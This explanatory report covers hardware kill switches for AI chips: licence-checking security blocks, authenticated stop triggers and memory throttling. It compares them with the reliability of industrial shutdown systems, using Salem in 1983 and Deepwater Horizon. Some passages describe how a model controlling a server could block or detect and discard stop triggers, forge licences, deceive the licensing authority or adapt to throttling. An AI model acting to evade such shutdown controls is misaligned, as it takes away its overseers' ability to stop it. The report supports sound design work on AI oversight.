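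This version depends on the chip's memory to detect old licences, and suitable memory may be scarce. Petrie guesses that existing chips have only tens or hundreds of unused bits that an attacker could not easily rewrite. If a chip had 100 bits to spare and used one per licence, each licence would have to last at least 18 days to cover five years. Switching the chip off wipes out the rest of its current licence, so a chip that restarted often would need longer licences still. Longer licences would make the kill switch slower, because the chip can keep running until its current licence expires.

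Owners might also save licences for later. Someone with ten unused six-day licences could keep a chip running for two months after the authority stopped issuing them. Petrie suggests that the authority could require proof that a chip has used its earlier licences before issuing more.

The firmware version is weaker against physical attack because the chip has only one licence check and one way of halting. The firmware could also have flaws, and a chip would remain vulnerable until it was updated to a corrected version. Petrie accepts these weaknesses because firmware is faster to develop. He estimated that a proof of concept would take about three months and a sturdier version six, while a hardware version would take two to four years. Physical attacks might also need expensive equipment and be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips.

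*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), proposes "operating licences" that a separate security module on each data-centre chip would check. The module would block the chip unless it had both a current licence and up-to-date firmware, so owners would have to install fixes for security flaws in older firmware.

CNAS would introduce the mechanism in stages, starting with firmware. Later chips would show visible signs of tampering, which might be enough where inspectors can visit occasionally. The final stage would aim to prevent tampering altogether. CNAS estimates that leading chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop adequate hardware security. Ansari describes a similar proposal from RAND that would cut a chip to 1 per cent of its performance when its licence expired.

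| | Security blocks | Firmware licensing | Security module |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of the licence check | Thousands of circuits across the chip | The chip's existing firmware | One hardened module |
| Hardware requirement | A new chip design | Common security features | Stronger security hardware than current chips have |
| Main physical weakness | Blocks lie exposed across the chip | One check, with little protection | One check, with stronger protection |

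### Protecting the blocks

An attacker could try to make a circuit malfunction while it checks a licence. Petrie argues that this kind of attack is unreliable even against one circuit, and that an attacker would have to succeed against thousands, each of which could check at a random time. A block could also contain a detector that resets the allowance to zero when it senses interference.

Other attacks would alter the circuit itself. Common circuit-editing tools can't resolve the features of the most advanced chips, and Petrie would place the security transistors beside the logic they guard, so that any alteration would risk ruining the chip. Ansari objects that the blocks are spread across the chip with no single tamper-proof boundary around them, though Petrie does suggest adding a protective enclosure or burying some blocks in hard-to-reach parts, such as the layers of a memory stack.

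Having many blocks does not help if the same flaw disables them all, which engineers call a common-cause failure. A saboteur could cause one by putting the same weakness into every block at the design stage. Petrie proposes auditing the design, then taking apart and photographing a random sample of finished chips. Any change to the master design would appear in every sampled chip, but inspectors would still have to recognise it among billions of transistors. If the saboteur had altered only one chip in 1,000, a sample of 1,000 would have about a 37 per cent chance of containing no altered chips.

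Petrie bases these defences on research into individual components. Nobody has tested them together, because no such chip exists.

### When a signature method fails

A weakness in ECDSA could make all of Petrie's main blocks fail at once. Anyone who could work out the private key from the public one could produce valid licences for every chip with that public key, without altering any circuits. Petrie was mainly concerned that quantum computers might one day make this possible.

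In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms and said the findings were not an immediate threat to the public. A senior British cybersecurity official called the discovery new and valid, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026).

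The New York Times reported that the weakness affects elliptic-curve cryptography, the family that includes ECDSA, according to *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today’s Encryption* (Tangermann, 2026). Slashdot's summary of the same reporting, *Anthropic, OpenAI Found Flaw In Weaker Version of Elliptic Curve Cryptography* (2026), adds that the flaw is in one version of the method and can be exploited without a quantum computer.

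Google also announced in *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) that from 15 March 2027 the browser will stop trusting certificate authorities' keys that use ECDSA with P-256, a common curve. Petrie's paper does not specify a curve, so the danger to his main design is uncertain. He could describe ECDSA as extensively validated in 2025, but a designer choosing an algorithm today would have good reason to pick a different one.

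One alternative is ML-DSA, an American standard for signatures that should withstand quantum computers. Its security comes from hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. In November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum attack on related lattice problems. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by an expert panel called the Cryptography Incident Review Group, concludes that the attack is nowhere near practical against ML-DSA. It estimates that the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations even against the standard's weakest setting.

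Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the attack has an advantage only when the structured parts of a lattice become extremely large. ML-DSA keeps those parts at a fixed, small size and gains strength by using more of them. CIRG nevertheless expects researchers to improve the attack soon. It recommends combining methods that rely on different mathematics and building systems that let people quickly replace a method that fails.

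Petrie's design follows the first recommendation by giving each chip several kinds of block, some of them resistant to quantum computers. Suppose a chip had 4,000 ECDSA blocks, 3,000 ML-DSA blocks and 3,000 blocks that use shared secret keys. If someone broke ECDSA, the chip would still need genuine licences for the other 6,000 blocks. However, ML-DSA signatures are at least 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for a typical ECDSA signature, and Petrie's estimate that the blocks would take up half a per cent of the chip covers only ECDSA blocks.

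The shared-key blocks would use AES-256, a standard encryption method, with a different key in each block so that a stolen key would unlock only one block. Recent research supports using more than one cryptographic method. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature method designed to resist quantum computers. It also reports a new attack on versions of AES with fewer rounds of scrambling than full AES. Neither attack affects systems now in use.

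Petrie also describes a block that uses no cryptography. It holds 10,000 secret bits, and the authority keeps a copy. For each licence, the block picks 50 positions at random and the authority supplies the matching bits. After 100 licences, someone who had saved every licence might know half the secret and would have to guess about 25 bits. Petrie estimates that this would take about a year at one guess per second. The estimate is a rough average and the margin is thin, but a designer could widen the margin by storing more bits.

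These blocks would receive licences monthly instead of daily to save memory. This would not normally slow the kill switch, because the daily blocks' licences would run out first and the chip would stop working. But if someone had broken the signature methods in the daily blocks, the chip could keep running for up to a month.

In Petrie's design, manufacturers fix the algorithms and public keys in the wiring, so the design does not follow CIRG's advice to make methods replaceable. In the firmware version, the manufacturer can issue an update with a new key or algorithm, but this works only if the signature protecting the update is still secure.

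### A model on a licensed chip

Petrie designed the blocks to stop thieves and smugglers, not a misbehaving model. If a model misbehaves on a properly licensed chip, the authority has no reason to refuse to renew the license until someone discovers the misbehavior.

A million chips with 1,000 blocks each, renewed twice a day, would need two billion signatures a day, or about 23,000 per second. The authority would have to automate nearly all of its approvals, probably by checking that each chip belonged to an approved owner. If a model caused harm without anyone noticing, the authority would still renew the licences for the chips it ran on.

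Once the authority refused to issue a licence, though, a model could not keep the chip running just by taking complete control of the server, as it could if the shutdown relied on software alone. It could block or delete licences, but this would only make the chip stop sooner. To keep the chip running, it would have to forge a signature, steal the authority's keys or deceive the people and systems that issue licences.

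In Petrie's design, cutting the power also resets every block's allowance to zero, so the chip cannot compute again without new licences. An ordinary accelerator can start again as soon as someone, or a model with access to the power controls, restores the electricity. An operator could therefore stop a chip of Petrie's design immediately by cutting the power, and ask the authority to refuse to renew its licences. In the firmware version, a chip with saved licences could restart without new ones.

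The authority could also respond to a danger that affected many models. Petrie imagines a leading developer discovering that a common training method produces AI systems that seek power and can develop biological weapons. The authority could then stop renewing licences for all chips, even those whose owners wanted to keep using them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* argues that such enforcement could give countries more confidence in one another's compliance and make cooperation on AI safety more attractive.

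Stopping every chip would be excessive if the problem were with one model. Petrie suggests that future licences might cover only particular model weights or approved workloads, so the authority could withdraw permission for one model and let others run. The chip would need a reliable way to identify what it was running, which the basic security blocks do not provide.

Petrie's list of likely attackers includes private groups and states, but not AI systems. Unreleased AI models, however, helped to uncover the weaknesses in existing cryptography that Anthropic and OpenAI announced. An algorithm's long record against human experts may therefore be weak evidence that it would withstand the most capable models, which are also the ones people would most need to be able to stop.

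## How would a chip that stops or slows on command work?

A chip that needs licences can keep computing for days after the authority decides to stop it, because it still has unused permission. A chip that stops or slows on command runs freely until it receives an authenticated trigger, then responds within microseconds.

### A 64-byte order to stop

Forzani designed a trigger circuit for GPUs. A trusted monitor outside the machine sends a 64-byte message, encrypted and authenticated with a shared secret key using the standard ChaCha20-Poly1305 method. If the message is genuine and a counter on the chip shows that it is not a repeat, the circuit disables or slows the GPU.

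The trigger travels as ordinary data. A GPU keeps recently used data in caches, which are small, fast memories, and writes it to the larger main memory over a set of wires. Forzani's circuit checks everything that crosses those wires for a valid trigger. The circuit has no software interface, and neither the operating system nor the AI model can detect it.

The 64-byte trigger still has to reach the GPU, usually through software that a model might control, so Forzani tried to hide it inside normal-looking text. The scheme turns the trigger's bytes into English sentences, and a language model on the GPU converts the sentences into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent their meaning. A decoding program then recovers the trigger from the embeddings.

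Forzani found that the disguise could be detected in two ways. The sentences stand out when a language model measures how predictable they are, and the decoding program runs noticeably differently from normal text processing. A model that controlled the server could look for either sign and discard the message.

The circuit is quick and small. Checking a trigger takes about 1,376 clock cycles, or just under one microsecond at the speed of Nvidia's A100 accelerator (1.41 billion cycles per second). The cryptographic part takes up less than a millionth of a GPU's area. A millionth of the H100's 80 billion transistors would be 80,000, about as many as in two of Petrie's security blocks. But Petrie would put thousands of blocks on each chip, while someone attacking Forzani's design with laboratory tools would have to defeat only one circuit.

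Forzani tested the design in circuit descriptions of two small open GPUs, TinyGPU and VortexGPU. Engineers write such descriptions before manufacturing a chip and can simulate them on a computer. The circuit accepted genuine triggers and rejected repeated ones. These tests show that the logic works, but they can't show how a manufactured chip would withstand physical attack.

In the tests, a valid trigger toggled the circuit, which suggests that a second trigger would undo the first. That would be useful after a false alarm, but it would also make the key more valuable to a thief, who could use it to turn a stopped chip back on. Petrie's main blocks avoid this risk because they contain only a public key. A trigger circuit would also need to store its counter and its stopped state when the power is off. Otherwise, restarting the machine could re-enable a stopped chip or make old triggers valid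 again.

### Slowing a chip instead of stopping it

Ma and Forzani argue that a complete shutdown suits a threat that is both certain and severe. People will often be unsure whether a model is dangerous, and a shutdown halts every harmless program on the same chip. Ma and Forzani propose throttling, which means slowing the chip by an amount that depends on how worried people are. The operator can then run the same model more slowly or switch to a smaller, weaker one. The *AI Kill Switch Act*, a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, lists throttling among the measures that officials should consider requiring.

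The proposed circuits limit the chip's supply of data and leave its arithmetic units alone. Each group of cores on a GPU has its own small "shared memory", and all the cores use a larger second-level cache that sits between them and the main memory. Ma and Forzani tested controls throughout this memory system on a simulated A100 and chose four. The table shows how much speed the chip loses when a control cuts its resource to one eighth or, for latency, makes the delay eight times as long.

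| Control | What the circuit does | Loss when reading a prompt | Loss when generating text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-level cache size | Keeps new data out of part of the cache | 80% | 3% |
| Second-level cache latency | Holds back each request before the cache handles it | 3% | 80% |
| Second-level cache bandwidth | Spaces out the cache's responses | 66% | 19% |
| Shared-memory access rate | Lets cores reach fewer sections of memory at once | 63% | 17% |

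The two activities respond differently because they use memory differently. A language model processes all the tokens of a prompt together, so the chip can load a block of weights once and apply it to thousands of tokens. This works well only if the data stays in the chip's cache. When the cache shrinks, the chip repeatedly discards data it will soon need and has to fetch it again from main memory. Longer memory delays hardly matter, because the chip has many other calculations to do while it waits.

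The model generates text one token at a time for each user and must read its weights again for every token. It does little arithmetic on each piece of data and reuses little of what is in the cache, so cache size makes almost no difference. But the chip has little else to do while it waits for data, so any extra delay slows it down directly.

Operators usually generate text for many users at once, which makes the work more like reading a prompt. Ma and Forzani varied the number of tokens the chip processed together from 128 to 4,096. Latency was the effective control for small batches, and the other three controls were effective for large ones. The change came somewhere between 512 and 1,024 tokens. Anyone throttling a chip therefore has to know how its operator is using it or apply several controls at once.

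Combining controls is less powerful than it sounds. If two controls each halved the speed and had nothing to do with each other, together they would leave a quarter of it:

0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25

Most pairs left more than a quarter, because the first control had already created the main bottleneck. A few left less. For example, shrinking the cache sends more traffic to main memory, so slowing main memory as well has a larger effect than it would alone.

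### Small circuits and fast reactions

The throttles reuse methods that chip designers already know. Intel, for instance, has long sold processors that can reserve parts of a cache for particular programs. Ma and Forzani measure the cost in flip-flops, circuits that each store one bit. For the latency control, each of the A100's 40 cache banks needs an 11-bit counter and a 256-bit buffer to hold the delayed request:

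(11 + 256) × 40 = 10,680 flip-flops

The bandwidth control needs 10,400 transistors and the cache-size control needs 5,120. The shared-memory control, which Malek first designed and tested as a circuit description, needs none. These numbers are negligible on a chip with tens of billions of transistors.

A control can change its setting in a single cycle, but the chip takes longer to settle at its new speed. With the deepest cut to shared-memory access, it settled within about 5,000 cycles, or 3.5 microseconds on an A100. The cache-size control took about 80,000 cycles, because old data stays usable in the closed part of the cache until the chip replaces it. Ma and Forzani convert this to about 50 milliseconds, but at 1,410 million cycles per second it is about 57 microseconds, roughly a thousandth of their figure. They give no settling time for text generation, where the delay mostly appears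 at the end of each calculation.

A chip processing a prompt would slow down within about 60 microseconds of receiving a trigger, even with Forzani's authentication check. Nearly all of the response time would be the time people take to notice the problem and decide to act.

### From one calculation to a whole model

Most of these figures come from single matrix multiplications. To estimate the effect on complete models, Ma and Forzani simulated the five main types of calculation in three models with freely available weights (DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3-70B and Mixtral-8x7B) and added up the times. The pattern was the same for all three. One part of text generation, in which the model uses information from earlier tokens, was much less sensitive to latency, but it took up only a small share of the total time.

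Nobody has yet run a whole model on a throttled chip. The estimate leaves out minor calculations and the gaps between them, and approximates one of DeepSeek-V3's calculations. It also covers one simulated accelerator, but a model as large as DeepSeek-V3 has to run on many. A memory throttle would slow accelerators less if they spend part of their time exchanging data with one another. Ma and Forzani expect the controls to work on newer GPUs, which have the same basic memory system, but their performance figures are all for an A100.

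They also ran six ordinary GPU programs, for tasks such as scientific computing and graphics. The memory controls slowed these far less than they slowed the language models, except for one physics simulation that relies heavily on shared memory. Switching off cores slowed nearly everything. A memory throttle could therefore slow a suspect model without much effect on a weather forecast running on the same chip. Protecting another customer's language model would be harder, because both models would use the same second-level cache. The shared-memory control is more precise, since it can slow some cores without slowing the rest.

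A capable model might rewrite its own code to need less of whatever resource was scarce. Ma and Forzani think it would gain little, because the software in their simulations already adapts to the resources available. Their argument is reasonable, but they did not have a model try this. Their assumption that nobody can alter the hardware is also doubtful when an attacker has the chip in hand. *Voltage glitch unlocks 80GB on Nvidia's CMP 170HX* (Amir, 2026) reports that disturbing the power supply removed a memory limit from a card that Nvidia had built as a weaker A100.

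### What a fivefold slowdown buys

An 80 per cent loss leaves a model running at a fifth of its normal speed. Suppose a harmful job needs ten hours of computing, and people throttle the chips after two. The remaining eight hours of work now takes 40, so the responders gain 32 hours. In general, if a job has R hours left and the chip runs at a fraction f of its normal speed, the time gained is:

R ÷ f − R

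At one fifth of normal speed, this comes to four times R. The gain is large only if the job still has a lot of time left to run. With five minutes left, the responders get an extra 20 minutes. If the harm takes just one short command, they may get a few seconds.

The throttle also slows only the computing. An agent that spends half its time waiting for websites and other programs would finish the remaining eight hours of work in 24 hours, not 40:

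4 + (4 × 5) = 24

The slowdown also depends on which control is used. Suppose an agent's chip spends 90 per cent of its time generating text and 10 per cent reading. Based on the losses in the table, the agent's work would take about 4.6 times as long if the cache's latency were raised, but only about 1.4 times as long if the cache were shrunk. If the work divides easily, an agent that got five times as many throttled chips would lose no time.

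People could use the extra hours to find out whether the alarm was real, look for other copies of the model and get permission for a full shutdown. But throttling only postpones the harm, so it is useless unless somebody is ready to act. A slowed model may still be faster than the people investigating it. A model that normally does a skilled person's working day in ten minutes would now need 50 minutes.

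The argument for throttling on weak evidence is that a mistaken slowdown should do less harm than a mistaken shutdown. At a fifth of normal speed, the AI model itself still loses 48 minutes of computing every hour, compared with 60 in a complete stop. Running at half speed loses only 30 minutes but gives responders much less extra time, eight hours instead of 32 in the first example. The larger benefit of throttling is that calculations already under way can continue and other kinds of program barely slow down.

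### False stops and missed stops

Both kinds of mistake have already happened with commercial GPUs. In 2021 Nvidia sold a graphics card, the RTX 3060, that ran at half speed when its owner used it to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum. The limiter combined hardware, firmware and driver software. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Confirms GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining Limiter Was Accidentally Deactivated* describes how Nvidia then released a test driver containing internal code that switched off the limiter for anyone who installed it. A throttle with no software interface would not fail in this way.

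Nvidia's data-centre GPUs have a "power brake", which resembles a trigger. It is a signal from outside the GPU, for example from the power supply, that cuts the speed of the GPU's cores by half or more. Nvidia's *NVML API Reference Guide* lists it among the reasons that a GPU may be running slowly. Dell's *PowerEdge* support note describes servers with H100s that performed badly while the brake was mistakenly on, until their owners updated the firmware. The brake shows that manufacturers can fit an external slowdown signal to a commercial accelerator, but it is cruder than the memory controls because it slows every program on the cores.

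Factory engineers have argued over the same choice for decades. They call a device "de-energise to trip" if it stops the plant when it loses power, and "energise to trip" if it needs power to stop the plant. A licence is like the first kind, and a trigger is like the second. EIT, an engineering college, describes unnecessary stops, or "spurious trips", as an accepted drawback of the first, fail-safe kind.

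*Energise to trip?*, a set of slides by the safety consultants Foord and Howard, cites data in which about 90 per cent of relay failures leave the circuit open. Such a failure would stop a plant needlessly if its safety system trips on losing power, but would leave the plant unprotected if the system needs power to trip. Foord and Howard conclude that the second kind, called energise-to-trip, can work but is more complex and easier to get wrong. *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, similarly warns that protection that has to do something active depends heavily on supplies such as electricity, so one failure can disable several safeguards together.

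| Event | Chip with a trigger | Chip with a licence |
|---|---|---|
| The authority decides to stop the chip | It stops within microseconds of receiving the order | It stops when its allowance runs out |
| The network fails | It keeps running | It stops if the failure outlasts its allowance |
| A model or operator blocks messages | It keeps running | It stops when its allowance runs out |
| Someone steals the authority's key | The thief can stop lawful chips, and perhaps restart stopped ones | The thief can run chips without permission |

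Some invented figures illustrate the trade-off. If the connection between the authority and a data centre is down 1 per cent of the time, about one trigger in 100 would fail to arrive when first sent. Suppose the chips instead use 24-hour licences and renew them when half the allowance is gone. A busy chip would always have between 12 and 24 hours left, so a network failure of less than 12 hours would not stop any busy chips. If a failure of more than a day happened once in five years, the owner would have one complete false stop in that time. However, the authority would have to wait 12 to 24 hours whenever it wanted to stop a busy chip.

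The 1 per cent figure applies only to accidents. A model or operator determined to keep the chip running could block every trigger, making a missed stop nearly certain. The licence is therefore the better defence against whoever controls the server. But an outside saboteur trying to shut down a rival's data centre could stop licensed chips with a long enough network failure, and would need a key to stop chips with triggers.

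Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* objects that kill switches create single points of failure. The objection is serious if one key works on every chip, because anyone who stole it could halt them all. Designers could limit the damage by giving each chip its own key. Petrie suggests something similar for licences, using different keys for different batches of chips.

A trigger can also stop working without anyone noticing. If the delivery route breaks, a licensed chip stops at its next missed renewal and the owner complains, but a chip with a trigger keeps running normally, so operators would have to send test triggers regularly. With monthly tests, a fault would go unnoticed for about 15 days on average. A throttle makes these tests less disruptive, since a chip could slow down for a fraction of a second and then recover. Licence renewals also miss some faults, such as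 a licence circuit stuck in the "allowed" position, which would go unnoticed until the authority refused a renewal.

A chip could have both mechanisms. The authority would send a trigger first, and if somebody blocked it, the chip would still stop when its licence ran out. With the 24-hour licences in the example, blocking the trigger would let a busy model run for at most one more day. The owner would risk false stops from both mechanisms, and the manufacturer would have to get two circuits right. Existing accelerators contain neither circuit. Ansari cites an estimate for a related mechanism, on-chip counting of operations: after it was developed, it would take another four years to be in enough of the chips in use.

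## How reliable are last-resort shutdown devices?

No accelerator on sale contains a licence or trigger circuit, so nobody can count how often one fails. Feldgoise and colleagues compare AI kill switches with the emergency shutdown systems of refineries and chemical plants, which have a much longer history. Engineers in those industries use standard formulas to estimate how often a shutdown device will fail. Accident investigators have also learned how devices with low estimated failure rates still failed.

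### Failure on demand

A shutdown device in an industrial plant is idle nearly all the time. People notice at once if a part fails in a way that stops the plant, but a failure that leaves the plant running stays hidden until someone tests the device or needs it. Engineers therefore measure reliability by the average probability of failure on demand, the chance that the device won't work when it is needed.

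IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs). For devices that people seldom need, the 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024) gives these bands:

| Level | Average probability of failure on demand | Worst case in the band |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 1 failure in 10 demands |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 1 in 100 |
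| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 1 in 10,000 |

For a single device, engineers can approximate the figure from the yearly rate of hidden failures, λ, and the time between tests in years, T:

average failure on demand ≈ λ × T ÷ 2

They divide by two because a fault is equally likely to appear at any time between tests, so on average it lies hidden for half the interval. Suppose a device has 0.02 hidden failures a year, or one every 50 years, and its owner tests it yearly:

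0.02 × 1 ÷ 2 = 0.01

This figure is on the border between SIL 1 and SIL 2. Testing the same device every month would lower it to about 0.0008, which is in the SIL 3 band.

The formula assumes that each test finds every hidden fault. The 61508 Association gives the example of a valve whose yearly test checks whether it closes but not whether it leaks. Leaks make up 15 per cent of the valve's failures, so the test can find at most 85 per cent of all failures. The rest stay hidden until someone restores the valve to as-new condition. In the Association's calculation for a complete shutdown system, realistic assumptions about testing raised the estimated failure rate from one in 717 demands to one in 295.

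### What two devices have in common

An owner can add a second device, so that the plant stops if either one works. The chance that both have failed grows with the square of the time since the last test. Averaged over the whole interval, it comes to a third of its final value:

(λ × T)² ÷ 3 = (0.02 × 1)² ÷ 3 ≈ 0.00013

The pair is about 75 times as reliable as a single device, but only if the two fail independently. The same batch of bad parts, the same flood or the same careless technician could disable both, which would be a common-cause failure. Engineers allow for this with a number called beta, the fraction of failures that strike both devices at once. If beta is 5 per cent, the calculation becomes:

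Shared failures: 0.05 × 0.02 × 1 ÷ 2 = 0.0005

Separate failures: (0.95 × 0.02 × 1)² ÷ 3 ≈ 0.0001

Total: about 0.0006

Shared failures now account for about four-fifths of the risk. A third device would nearly eliminate the risk from separate failures, but the total risk would still be about 0.0005. In the 61508 Association's example, beta is 10 per cent for a pair of valves, and shared failures work out from the example's inputs to about nine-tenths of the pair's risk.

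Beta therefore matters more than almost any other input to the calculation, and it is hard to determine. The Association observes that engineers typically use the most conservative values without a proper evaluation.

### Ten thousand copies of one design

Petrie proposes putting up to 10,000 security blocks on a chip, each able to halt some essential logic. If each block had a 1 per cent chance of being stuck in the "allowed" position, and these faults were independent, the chance that all 10,000 were stuck would be 10 to the power of −20,000. No real machine is that reliable. The calculation shows only that independent failures are a negligible risk, and that the remaining risk comes from whatever the blocks have in common.

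Identical blocks come from the same circuit description, and the same people check it. Suppose there is one chance in 200 that the description contains a mistake that lets a block keep running after its allowance reaches zero. The chance that the chip fails to stop when it should is then at least one in 200, whether it has one block or 10,000. If the mistake is there, every other chip of that model would have it too, so the authority could find that none of them stopped.

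The formula for hidden failures also doesn't fit design mistakes, which are present from the first day. Testing more often helps only if a test happens to create the conditions in which the mistake matters. The 61508 Association's calculations cover only random hardware failures. Engineers have to control design mistakes in other ways, such as independent reviews.

Petrie's main defence is variety. Manufacturers could mix cryptographic methods and make several physical layouts of the same block. Different layouts would help against a manufacturing defect, but a mistake in the original circuit description would appear in all of them. Blocks with different cryptographic methods might still use the same type of counter. In some versions, several blocks would also share the circuit that supplies the high voltage for writing to permanent memory, so one fault there could affect them all.

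Suppose a chip had three kinds of block, any one of which could stop it, and each kind had a one in 200 chance of a serious design mistake. If the mistakes were independent, the probability that all three kinds were flawed would be one in eight million. But if 5 per cent of such mistakes affected all three kinds, perhaps because one team wrote the specification, the probability would be about one in 4,000. Using three kinds instead of one would still be useful, since it would make a complete failure about 20 times less likely, but independent mistakes would make it 40,000 times less likely.

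### Stopping when nothing is wrong

Extra blocks make false stops more likely, because any one of them can halt its part of the chip by mistake. If each block stops wrongly once in a million years, a chip with 10,000 blocks will have this many false stops a year:

10,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.01

About 1 per cent of chips would therefore stop by mistake each year. A data centre with 100,000 accelerators would lose nearly three a day, and each false stop could interrupt a job running on thousands of others. Cutting the losses to one chip in 10,000 a year would require each block to run for an average of 100 million years without a false stop.

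Industrial plants reduce false stops by voting. A plant might have three pressure sensors and shut down only if at least two report danger, so one faulty sensor can't stop it. However, the plant is unprotected if any two have hidden failures. If each sensor averages 0.02 hidden failures a year and is tested yearly, independent failures would add about 0.0004 to the probability that the sensors fail to trigger a shutdown when one is needed. With two sensors, either of which can stop the plant, they would add about 0.00013.

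A chip with thousands of blocks could get much of the same benefit at less cost if it had enough spare circuitry to work normally after one block stopped. Over five years, about 5 per cent of chips would have at least one false stop, but only about 0.1 per cent would have two or more. An attacker would still have to defeat 9,999 blocks. Spare circuitry would not help if a design mistake, such as a counter that failed after a certain number of renewals, stopped all the blocks at once.

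False stops can also weaken protection by giving people a reason to bypass a device. Some boat owners, for example, tie the kill cord to the boat instead of wearing it, which keeps the engine running even if they fall overboard. An owner whose chips kept stopping might similarly stockpile licences or ask for an exemption.

### Salem's automatic shutdown, 1983

At the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey, an electric current held the control rods out of the reactor core. The current passed through two circuit breakers, and if either one opened, the rods would fall into the core and stop the reaction. Each breaker had two coils that could open it. The undervoltage coil opened the breaker when the coil lost power, so a power failure would shut down the reactor. The shunt coil had to receive power to open the breaker. The automatic protection system used only the undervoltage coils, but the operators'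 manual switch used both kinds.

Staff at the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had been assuming that a reactor's shutdown system would fail about three times in 100,000 demands (NRC, 1983). That rate would put it in the SIL 4 band. An earlier study of another Westinghouse reactor had estimated 3.6 failures in 100,000 demands, with an upper bound of 10.

On 22 February 1983, with Salem's Unit 1 at 20 per cent power, the water in a steam generator fell too low and the protection system signalled for a shutdown. Neither breaker opened. At about the same time, a supervisor ordered a manual shutdown, and an operator carried it out about three seconds after the signal. Staff concluded that the automatic system had worked. A computer had recorded the times of the signals, but the plant's procedures did not require anyone to examine them. Staff restarted the reactor the next day.

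On 25 February, with the reactor at 12 per cent power, both breakers failed again, and the operators shut the reactor down about 25 seconds later. Investigators found the earlier failure in the computer record only after this second one. The reactor was not damaged, because it was at low power and the operators acted quickly. *LER No. 272/83-011 and -012*, a later NRC analysis, estimated that the two events together had carried about a 0.5 per cent chance of core damage.

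The breakers failed because of friction in the latches that connected them to their undervoltage coils. Westinghouse had recommended lubrication and other maintenance in 1974, after a similar breaker malfunctioned at another plant, but Salem's owner said it had never known of that advice. The plant did no preventive maintenance on the breakers from installation in 1976 until January 1983. The workers who did it then, and the Westinghouse representative helping them, didn't know about the 1974 advice either. The breakers passed tests after that work but failed a month later.

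NRC's *Bulletin 83-01* (1983) lists earlier breaker failures at Salem and four other plants. Each involved only one of the two breakers, so none prevented an automatic shutdown. These failures were a warning that the same part was sticking in the same way at several plants, but people could also take them as proof that having two breakers worked.

The undervoltage coil was fail-safe against a loss of power but not against a sticky latch. Houston (1983), in *Proposed Scram Breaker Test Frequencies at Salem Unit 1*, attributed more than 70 per cent of known failures of these breakers to the undervoltage mechanism. He suggested that heating from the coil's constant current might be part of the reason. The shunt coils, which were not fail-safe, worked both times. Designers who call a device fail-safe therefore have to say which faults it is safe against.

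Houston, an NRC official, also calculated how often the plant would have to test the breakers to reach the target of three failures in 100,000 demands. The answer depended on what he assumed:

| Assumption | Failure data | Time between tests |
|---|---|---|
| The pair fails as one system | 1 failure of the pair in 250 reactor-years | About 6 days |
| The breakers fail independently | 21 single failures in 220 reactor-years | About 35 days |
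| The breakers fail independently | Westinghouse's own data | 2.5 years |

The plant had been testing the undervoltage coils every 62 days. If the pair failed as one system, that schedule gave about 34 failures in 100,000 demands, 11 times the target. Houston warned that his models might be grossly oversimplified. He also thought testing the shunt coils every week might do harm, because during a test a single fault could prevent an automatic shutdown, and workers might not restore the system properly afterwards.

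NRC's *Issue 75* records that the agency required reactors by Westinghouse and another manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, to send the automatic signal to the shunt coils too. The agency also required all plants to test their different shutdown mechanisms separately. These measures addressed the shared weakness instead of simply adding a third breaker of the same kind. Petrie's variety of blocks is meant to do much the same.

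### Deepwater Horizon's dead-man system, 2010

The drilling rig Deepwater Horizon had a blowout preventer, a stack of sealing devices, on top of an oil well in the Gulf of Mexico. One device, the blind shear ram, had two blades that could cut the drill pipe and seal the well. A dead-man system was supposed to close the ram automatically if the preventer lost electrical power, communications and hydraulic pressure from the rig.

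A chip without a licence stops working, but the blowout preventer had to act after it lost contact with the rig. To do that, it needed charged batteries, working valves, stored hydraulic pressure and enough force to cut steel pipe.

The rig's owner, Transocean, and the oil company BP both required two barriers against a blowout. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2014), an open blowout preventer counted as one barrier because people assumed that the crew or the emergency systems could close it. The dead-man system had two control units, a blue pod and a yellow pod, and either could close the ram. Norwegian industry guidance requires safety integrity level (SIL) 2 for sealing a well but sets no level for cutting a pipe and then sealing the well, which was the dead-man system's task.

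On 20 April 2010, oil and gas reached the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig and exploded, killing 11 people. The US Chemical Safety Board later examined the two control pods that were meant to activate the well's blowout preventer in an emergency. It found that faulty wiring in the blue pod had drained a battery, so that pod couldn't work. In the yellow pod, someone had miswired a critical valve so that its two coils opposed each other, and the valve would probably have stayed shut if both coils had worked. But another dead battery had disabled one coil, which let the other open the valve, so the emergency system probably activated only because one fault cancelled out another.

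The blades still did not seal the well. The pipe had buckled and moved off-center in the blowout preventer, so the blades cut only part of it. The crew had sealed the well with another device minutes earlier, but the blades punctured the pipe, and oil and gas began to flow again.

Investigators disagreed about what had happened. Bud's Offshore Energy (2010), an industry blog, relayed an early finding that faults in the two pods had very likely prevented the dead-man system from working. The Board had results from later tests, some of them court-ordered, and found that the people who ran the first tests had misunderstood their equipment, thinking they were powering one coil when they were powering both, and vice versa. The Board considers its own account the most likely but does not rule out every alternative.

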